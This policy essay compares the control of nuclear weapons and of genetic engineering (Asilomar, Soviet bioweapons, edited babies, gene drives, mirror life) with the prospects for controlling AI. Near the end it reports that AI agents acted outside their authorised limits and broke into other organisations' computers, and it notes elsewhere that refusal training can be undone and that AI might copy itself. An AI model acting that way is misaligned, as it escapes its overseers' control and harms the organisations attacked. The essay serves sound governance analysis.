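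In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, whatever their purpose. An exemption for peaceful explosions would have let a country call a weapons test a rocket experiment, much as India called its 1974 test "peaceful". Orion, a project to build a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, could no longer test its engine and ended in 1965.

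The test ban treaty was only one of the reasons Orion ended. NASA had already committed to chemical rockets for the Moon, the Air Force could not find a convincing military use for Orion, and launches from the ground would have spread fallout. Dyson himself came to support the ban and testified in favour of it.

He later sketched a larger version for travel between the stars. It would use 300,000 hydrogen bombs, more than four times the number of warheads in the world in 1986, to reach about 3 per cent of light speed and pass the nearest stars after about 130 years. A government could hardly allow such a ship and still control nuclear weapons, because it would have to trust the ship's owners with the largest nuclear arsenal in history.

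### Success or luck?

People who see the nuclear record as a partial success can point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons, arsenals have shrunk, and eight decades have passed without nuclear war. Others attribute much of this to luck, because a few accidents could easily have ended differently. The evidence for success is stronger on the spread of weapons than on the avoidance of war. Dozens of countries have separately faced the choice of whether to build a bomb, and most have decided against it, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Luck is harder to rule out as the reason the great powers have avoided nuclear war, because their rivalry is a single case.

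If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 46 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year it would have been about 93 per cent, and at 5 per cent only about 2 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a very high annual risk, but someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Over the next century, the lower figure would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war and the higher one about 63 per cent.

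## How well was genetic engineering controlled?

Genetically engineered organisms can reproduce, so governments cannot count them as they count warheads. The work also needs only ordinary laboratories, not huge enrichment plants. Yet early in the field's history, researchers voluntarily halted work and kept to the agreement, whereas Szilard's earlier attempt to keep fission secret failed when one laboratory refused to join.

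### The letter of 1974

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

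They worried because *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. A new gene might therefore spread among people and animals with unpredictable effects. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group, had already postponed an experiment of his own. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971 to object. Berg planned to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and Pollack feared that the combined DNA might end up in bacteria that live in people. Many people had already been exposed to the virus because it had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine.

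According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, but full compliance is plausible because few groups had mastered the technique and several of its leading practitioners had signed the letter. A biologist who broke the moratorium could gain little without publishing the result, which would have exposed the breach. The moratorium also lasted only about seven months.

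### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the work should resume. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg chose whom to invite. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The scientists disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the halt without detailed restrictions. When one panel proposed strict rules, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. The lawyers then alarmed the scientists by explaining who might be liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people, including Watson, voted against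 it.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most work to proceed, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These precautions, which it called "containment", were meant to keep organisms inside the laboratory, not to limit who had the technology.

| Estimated risk | Example | Physical precautions | Bacteria and DNA carriers |
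|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth | The safest available |
| Moderate | DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure that stops air from leaking out | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside |
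| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested to grow only in the laboratory |

They still ruled out a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. A bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is harmless even if someone lets it out by mistake. Roy Curtiss, one of the participants, later engineered a strain that needed nutrients it could not find in the human gut. This is similar to designing a probe that depends on chips it cannot make.

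### From guidelines to looser guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work on recombinant DNA, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical precaution and three of biological precaution. At the middle biological level, about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still survive. The guidelines therefore also required physical barriers.

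The NIH enforced the guidelines mainly by threatening to withhold funding. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress proposed at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, but none passed. Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a DNA carrier before the NIH had certified it.

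Some towns went further. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 to question scientists. The city then adopted the NIH rules and added a biohazards committee and regular inspections. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that such negotiations mattered more than the scientists' own restraint. They clearly helped win public trust, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. But the halt and the first rules came before any town had acted.

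The NIH loosened its guidelines in January 1979, especially for work with *E. coli*. No experiment had caused harm, and a 1977 meeting had concluded that the weakened strain used in laboratories was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists had also found that many animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so most would not work in bacteria without further engineering. By 1978 modified bacteria were making human insulin. The precautions probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

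The lack of accidents might mean that the precautions worked or that there was little danger. The second explanation is more likely for ordinary experiments, because many more laboratories later did many more of them under looser rules, still without an epidemic. The original caution wasn't foolish, though, because the scientists could not have known this in 1975. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the dispute, argues for judging them by what they knew at the time.

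### What Asilomar left out

Critics object that the meeting limited itself to accidents. GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that it excluded human genetic alteration and deliberate misuse, and focused "on the means, not the ends". In Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, the historian Susan Wright says the organisers had to keep future military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda to win support for voluntary rules. Both pages come from campaign groups, but nobody disputes that the meeting considered only accidents. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* also notes that the meeting excluded biological weapons.

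The conference's membership was narrow too. The organisation Science for the People sent an open letter asking that the halt continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy thinks the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of people around the world seriously. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation protected scientists' independence for a while but led to distrust in the long run.

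A small group of experts with a narrow question could agree in four days, which a broader meeting might not have managed. But the group's rules suited people who wanted to avoid accidents, and could not stop a government that wanted weapons or a doctor who wanted to alter children.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar. At the end of the meeting, their spokesman said that the scientific community could remain united even in a politically divided world. By then, the Soviet government had been secretly expanding its biological weapons programme for about three years, though the five delegates may not all have known.

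The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Britain then proposed a treaty to ban these weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed two provisions from the British draft: a ban on weapons research and a system of on-site checks.

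Soviet leaders approved the expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded them that the newest biotechnology could produce weapons. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the plan as an attempt to create new strains through genetic engineering. The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary medicines and veterinary products as cover.

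Smithson interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists. New recruits thought they were doing normal research. Those with higher clearance were told that they were defending the country against a secret American programme, and only those above them learned that the work was offensive. Few people knew everything that happened even in their own institute, so a colleague was unlikely to expose a breach the way one might have in 1974.

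The Americans had made the cover story more believable. According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent until 1971 to tell the Soviets that the American programme was continuing after 1969. His interviews convinced him that this did not affect the Soviet decision. Even so, the deception was a reckless way to prepare for a treaty that relied entirely on trust.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times in little more than a year. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but talks on letting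 inspectors into military sites collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

The treaty may have helped in other countries by making biological weapons disreputable. It failed to stop a powerful government determined to cheat, and for almost two decades no one outside could prove the cheating. Even so, Soviet planners got less from genetic engineering than they wanted, because their stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains.

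### Why biology has no uranium

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the uranium and plutonium that pass through a few expensive plants to check that none is missing. Weighing is little use in biology, because microbes multiply. A culture that doubles every hour grows almost 17 million-fold in a day if its food lasts, so a thief could grow a large supply from a sample too small for the owner to miss.

The equipment is also common. Smithson points out that the fermenters that factories use to make medicines, dairy products and alcohol could make weapons. The buildings have few features a satellite could recognise, and even inspectors inside find it hard to tell peaceful work from military work. Many governments therefore think nobody can verify the treaty. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

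Smithson disagrees, because UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme in the 1990s. They compared records, questioned scientists and pressed Iraq until it admitted making the weapons. This shows that skilled inspectors can find a programme without a choke point to guide them. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN could keep sanctions in place while Iraq withheld answers. No one could put the Soviet Union under that kind of pressure.

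One reader of The Hastings Center's *Gene Drive Technology* comments that only nations can afford nuclear weapons, while genetic tools are cheap and already widespread. This is true, but the tools are harder to use than the comment implies. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of specialists and still got limited results from genetic engineering. The need for experience is therefore also a barrier, but an unreliable one, because methods get simpler and knowledge spreads.

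Made-to-order DNA is the nearest thing to a choke point today. Many of the companies that sell it check customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Most countries do not require this screening, and laboratories can increasingly buy machines to make DNA themselves. Screening is still worthwhile because it needs the cooperation of far fewer people than a rule for every laboratory would.

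### Edited children

Altering human embryos is the part of genetic engineering that could lead to the augmented descendants Rees imagines on Mars. An edit to an adult's blood or liver cells disappears when the patient dies, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell, including those that become eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it.

Human gene editing became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use.

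The statement held for less than three years. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already protect such children from infection without editing them, so editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for little benefit. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV.

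A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) calls the case a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. The edited genes cannot be recalled, because the children who carry them have the same right as anyone else to grow up and have families.

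Scientists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing in 2019, but this time many of their leading colleagues thought it unnecessary or unhelpful. National academies in 2020 and the World Health Organization in 2021 proposed conditions and oversight instead. Rules still vary widely between countries. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, although lawyers disagreed about whether the country's law allowed it.

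Private money has since made restraint harder. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to study correcting disease-causing genes in embryos. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first find out whether editing could be safe. Since 2015 Congress has used a clause in the annual budget to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to create edited babies. But Congress has to renew the clause every year, and a company could look for a more permissive country.

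A ban on edited babies has to cover many more people than the halt of 1974 did, and for much longer. Fertility clinics operate all over the world, and some parents would pay for an edit without caring whether anyone publishes it. But this technology is still far from making a new species. He Jiankui changed one gene, whereas traits such as bone strength or intelligence depend on hundreds or thousands, most with tiny effects. Human generations also take 20 to 30 years, so even a society that edited all its children would have decades to notice what was happening.

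### Genes that spread by themselves

An edited person passes on an edited gene no faster than any other gene. A gene drive is designed to spread faster. Normally an animal has two copies of each chromosome and gives one, chosen at random, to each of its young, so a new gene reaches about half of them. A drive changes the odds in four steps:

1. An animal inherits the drive on one chromosome and an ordinary version of the other.
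2. The drive produces an enzyme that cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the drive chromosome as a template, and so copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the young inherit it, and the same thing happens in them.

If a share *p* of the chromosomes in a population carry the drive, and copying succeeds in a fraction *e* of the animals with one copy, the share in the next generation is

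p′ = p + ep(1 − p).

This assumes that animals mate at random and that the drive doesn't harm them. An ordinary gene has *e* = 0, so its share stays the same. With perfect copying, a drive's share goes from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent in nine generations. If copying works only half the time, this takes 19 generations (arithmetic). A careless release could therefore spread widely even if the drive worked badly.

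The best-known purpose of gene drives is to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a drive that makes female mosquitoes infertile and wiped out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Wild populations are larger and more varied, and a mutation where the enzyme cuts can make some mosquitoes resistant. The method also works only in species that reproduce sexually, and it is slow in those with long generations. In humans, nine generations would take about two centuries.

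Daniel Callahan, who co-founded The Hastings Center, compares gene drives with the atomic bomb. In both cases, nobody can erase the knowledge, and an unauthorised scientist might use it. But a gene drive spreads by copying itself, so it is much more like a self-copying probe than a bomb.

Scientists have proposed several safeguards for gene drives. They can work behind multiple barriers, or in places where an escaped insect could not find a mate. They can put the cutting enzyme and the gene they want to spread at different places on the chromosomes, so that the enzyme is passed on normally and gradually disappears. Some designs spread only if modified animals make up a large enough share of the local population, so a few escapees die out. A second drive could also overwrite the first, but releasing it would carry its own risks and leave engineered DNA behind.

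A gene drive also crosses borders, so one country's permission is not enough, and a government that stops a project at home cannot stop mosquitoes arriving from a neighbouring country. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for case-by-case risk assessment and for seeking the consent of affected communities before any release. The United States is not a member. At the International Union for Conservation of Nature's congress in October 2025, members narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case separately. Two months earlier, Burkina Faso's government had shut down a leading anti-malaria project that was working towards gene drives, although the modified mosquitoes it had released did not carry one.

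### Mirror life

The latest attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium, and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They asked funders not to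 pay for making one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

The biologist Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but gave it up. Michigan Public (2025) reported that she joined about 300 people, a deliberately more diverse group than in 1975, at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar that February. Many participants supported a call not to create mirror life, and scientists have since discussed at further meetings where research should stop.

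Some chemists think the alarm is premature. They doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world of ordinary life, and they worry that a broad ban would stop useful work on mirror-image molecules. Such molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The warning did not recommend banning those medicines, so the disagreement is about how close researchers should be allowed to come to making a living mirror cell.

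A halt on mirror life has most of the advantages that made the halt of 1974 work. Few laboratories have the skills, scientists who do the work support the restraint, and no company would lose a product. Biologists also raised the alarm years before anyone could build mirror bacteria, an advantage that nuclear physicists never had. But the halt of 1974 had to last only seven months, while this one has to last until someone shows that mirror bacteria would be safe, which may never happen. Meanwhile, each advance in making mirror-image enzymes and other parts would leave less work for anyone who decided to ignore the halt and build the bacteria.

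## What do those two histories tell us about controlling AI?

Training a leading AI model takes scarce equipment, much as making a bomb takes scarce uranium. But the trained model is a file of numbers that engineers have set using data, and it is as easy to multiply as a culture of bacteria. A file of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and a gigabit internet connection can send it anywhere in a little over two hours (arithmetic).

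AI therefore has something in common with both of the older technologies:

| | Nuclear energy | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choke point | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Weak: made-to-order DNA and practical experience | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Cost of another copy | Each bomb needs new material | Almost nothing for a microbe | Almost nothing for the file, but running it takes chips |
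| Visibility to inspectors | High: large plants, and material they can weigh | Low: a weapons plant resembles a medicine factory | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
| Capable actors | Nine states with weapons, about 30 countries with power stations | Thousands of laboratories | A few companies at the frontier, many users of open models |
| Civil and military uses | Partly separable | Hard to separate | Very hard to separate |
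| Agreement on the danger | Strong since 1945 | Strong on epidemics, weak on edited children | Weak |
| Spreads or acts by itself | No | Can reproduce and spread | Can act, and might copy itself to other computers |

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see only one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which is that both need scarce physical inputs. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Chip production is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips.

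Chips are a less durable choke point than uranium, however. Physics fixes how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, but engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about ten in a decade. A limit on chips would then have to become stricter every year to keep the same model out of reach. Inspectors would also have a harder job, because a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

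### Four precedents

In his study for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, genetic engineering, the internet and encryption. He asked how dangerous each technology was, whether it had both military and civil uses, how hard the field was to enter, and whether governments could control any physical part of the technology. He also looked at whether the people involved agreed on norms and how well governments worked with private companies.

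His advice depends on how AI develops. If it proves very dangerous and needs scarce equipment, an international agency like the IAEA might be suitable. If the danger is small, governments could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to make, he favours building agreement among researchers, as biologists did in 1975.

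He cites encryption as a warning. In the 1970s, academics invented a method that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, feared that the method would spread abroad. It tried to stop public funding for the research, and then to restrict the research under arms export rules. After a public row, it negotiated an agreement with universities on reviewing sensitive work.

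That agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need encryption too. American companies could not export their strongest products, so foreign rivals took some of their customers. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. The controls also left behind deliberately weak versions made for export. In 2023, researchers found flaws in a radio standard used by emergency services that were connected with this practice.

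The history of encryption is a good guide to AI models that anyone can download, because controlling either one would require a government to stop people from sharing files. It is a poorer guide to the largest models, which, unlike encryption, don't run on just any computer.

Vermeer chose his four cases partly because influential people were already citing them as models for AI, so the cases can suggest what helps control succeed, but not how often it does. He also classes genetic engineering as having no military use, based on policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. This leaves out the secret Soviet weapons programme and makes the history look more reassuring than it was.

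### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Klyman and Piliero think AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI model might help one chemist design a medicine and another design a nerve agent. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has a model's file can undo this with a little more training. Private firms also dominate the field. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two.

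The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disagrees with part of this. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where peaceful use ended, and governments had to negotiate that line. Uranium enrichment is an example, since the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Governments could negotiate a line for AI too, perhaps based on how much computing a company uses or what its model can do in tests. That line would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample far more reliably than anyone can measure everything a model can do.

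Röhrlich also rejects the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. They took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and several of those involved thought the spread was unstoppable. An AI disaster might likewise start a race to build better AI, as Hiroshima did with bombs, rather than lead quickly to international control.

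Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what countries do with AI if governments cannot limit who has it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their navies would give warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but neither country gave up any ships. Similar agreements could require countries to report AI accidents or announce large training runs. Rivals might also share safety technology, as Klyman and Piliero say the United States did when it shared with the Soviet Union the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such agreements are easier to reach than bans, but they work only if the parties can control their own systems.

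### Acting too early or too late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. While it is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Vermeer gives the internet's address system as an example. A different design might have made it harder for governments to censor websites, but the system's designers had little reason to think about censorship.

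Nuclear energy and genetic engineering show how much timing matters. Szilard raised the alarm too early to be believed, and the Baruch Plan came too late, when the United States already had bombs. The biologists of 1974 acted after they had learned to join DNA but before any industry depended on it.

Starting with strict rules and loosening them later, as the biologists did, is a sensible way to deal with the dilemma, because nobody has to persuade an established industry to accept new limits.

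But restrictions can become entrenched too. Korzekwa argues that this happened to nuclear power. Companies usually learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them, and they did so with nuclear power stations until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers learned less about building the stations cheaply and safely, and high costs became another reason not to build. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, has a similar problem. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the small experiments that could help to show it.

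A temporary limit on AI should therefore allow the research people need to decide when to lift it. But some of that research requires building more capable models, which the limit is meant to delay.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some technologies might cause their worst harm before anyone can correct the mistake. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless something prevents this.

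Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because students would eventually have worked out the method. Governments could not have removed every piece of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people worldwide would have had both the wish and the means. Real nuclear bombs need scarce material, but Bostrom points out that this was luck, since nobody chose the laws of physics.

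His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop every individual from acting, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

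Bostrom describes four ways in which this could happen:

- A technology lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
- It gives powerful states a strong reason to use enormous force, for example because whoever strikes first wins.
- It rewards a great many people for slightly harmful actions that add up to a disaster, as a much worse form of global warming would.
- It contains a hidden danger, so that even careful people decide to use it and are wrong.

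He illustrates the last with two calculations from the American bomb programme. During the war, physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954, they predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of about six megatons of TNT. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation.

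AI could be dangerous in more than one of these ways. An open model that helped people make a deadly virus would be an example of the first, and a military race would be an example of the second. If a company tested a model carefully, judged it safe and then lost control of it, that would be close to the fourth.

Bostrom considers four remedies, the first of which is to restrict invention. He thinks stopping invention everywhere would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as monitoring for new diseases.

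Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose a new weapon could need anywhere from one to a million malicious users to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people would then reduce the chance of disaster by only about five percentage points, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and there are six such steps.

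The other remedies are much stronger policing and much stronger global government. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The political harm could be a far bigger problem than the expense. A dictator could use the system to crush opposition, and people might stop saying anything unusual. If a world government fell into bad hands, no independent country would be left as an example of a better way to live.

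Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He does not claim that it is true, or that the remedies are worth these drawbacks. Even if the hypothesis is true, the remedy could be worse than the danger. Suppose a world surveillance state reduced the risk of devastation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should reject the surveillance state.

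Narrower measures are less burdensome where a choke point exists. Controls on uranium, for example, have not required watching every citizen. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA, so laboratories would not need their own machines to make it. The strongest reason to take his hypothesis seriously is that a dangerous discovery could spread in days, while the institutions needed to control it take years to build.

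### Can people stop a powerful technology?

Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* criticizes as misleading the common argument that resisting AI is as hopeless as the hand weavers' resistance to mechanical looms. The belief that resistance is hopeless can help make itself true, because a company that thinks its rivals will build something anyway has less reason to hold back. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar point from Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

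The historical record does not support the claim in its strong form. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes many technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. By Maas's count, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need further study.

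The AI researcher Katja Grace gives a similar list, with more civilian examples, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It includes human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without a worldwide agreement, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. These examples show that restraint is possible, though not always wise. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects more cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not.

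Many of the examples are weak evidence about AI, because the people who gave something up did not lose much. A bomb of Teller's size would have been hard to deliver, and smaller bombs could have destroyed most of its targets. Maas also includes the early electric car and attributes its decline partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain the decline at least as well.

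The best test cases are technologies that were valuable as well as feasible. Korzekwa discusses three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet nobody has deployed it. He credits scientists and campaigners with preventing most of the research, but their influence had limits. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, published an article on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold in two years.

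Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases is that companies had less to gain from those technologies than they do from AI. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, so no company could keep most of the profit. AI companies can sell what they build, so they are more tempted to build it. He also notes that partly controlling AI may not be enough. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, but a single sufficiently dangerous AI might threaten everybody.

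The number of developers matters for the same reason. If each of ten companies had a 95 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would hold back for ten years would be about 0.6 per cent. With three companies, it would be about 21 per cent. Real companies influence one another, so a shared rule or a strong taboo could make restraint much more likely than this, and one defection could make it much less likely.

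Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to produce anything useful, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. AI barely has the first two features, because each new model brings in money and several companies compete to build the next. The evidence therefore supports delay more strongly than permanent prevention. The abandoned nuclear programmes also suggest that countries will give up something valuable if they get something in return, such as an ally's protection.

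Two biases make this record hard to interpret. People forget the weapons that nobody built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Maas suspects that historians also misread some decisions to hold back, because they assume afterwards that the technology would never have worked.

The other bias makes failures of control look less dangerous than they are, because only survivors can count near-accidents. If a hundred planets each faced ten nuclear crises, and each crisis had a 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, about 11 planets would survive. Historians on every surviving planet could list ten crises that ended safely, and might conclude that crises usually end that way (arithmetic). The two biases do not cancel out, because the first concerns how often people hold back and this one concerns what happens when they do not.

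### Pauses and promises in 2026

In 2026 some AI companies began to restrain themselves, at least briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had acted outside their authorised limits and in some cases broken into other organisations' computers. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its latest models' training, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more of its training in September. It also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

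These pauses show that a company can stop when it sees a specific danger in its own systems. They are much weaker evidence that a whole industry can stop together. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In 1978, Moravec also cited competition as his reason for thinking that no country would halt alone.

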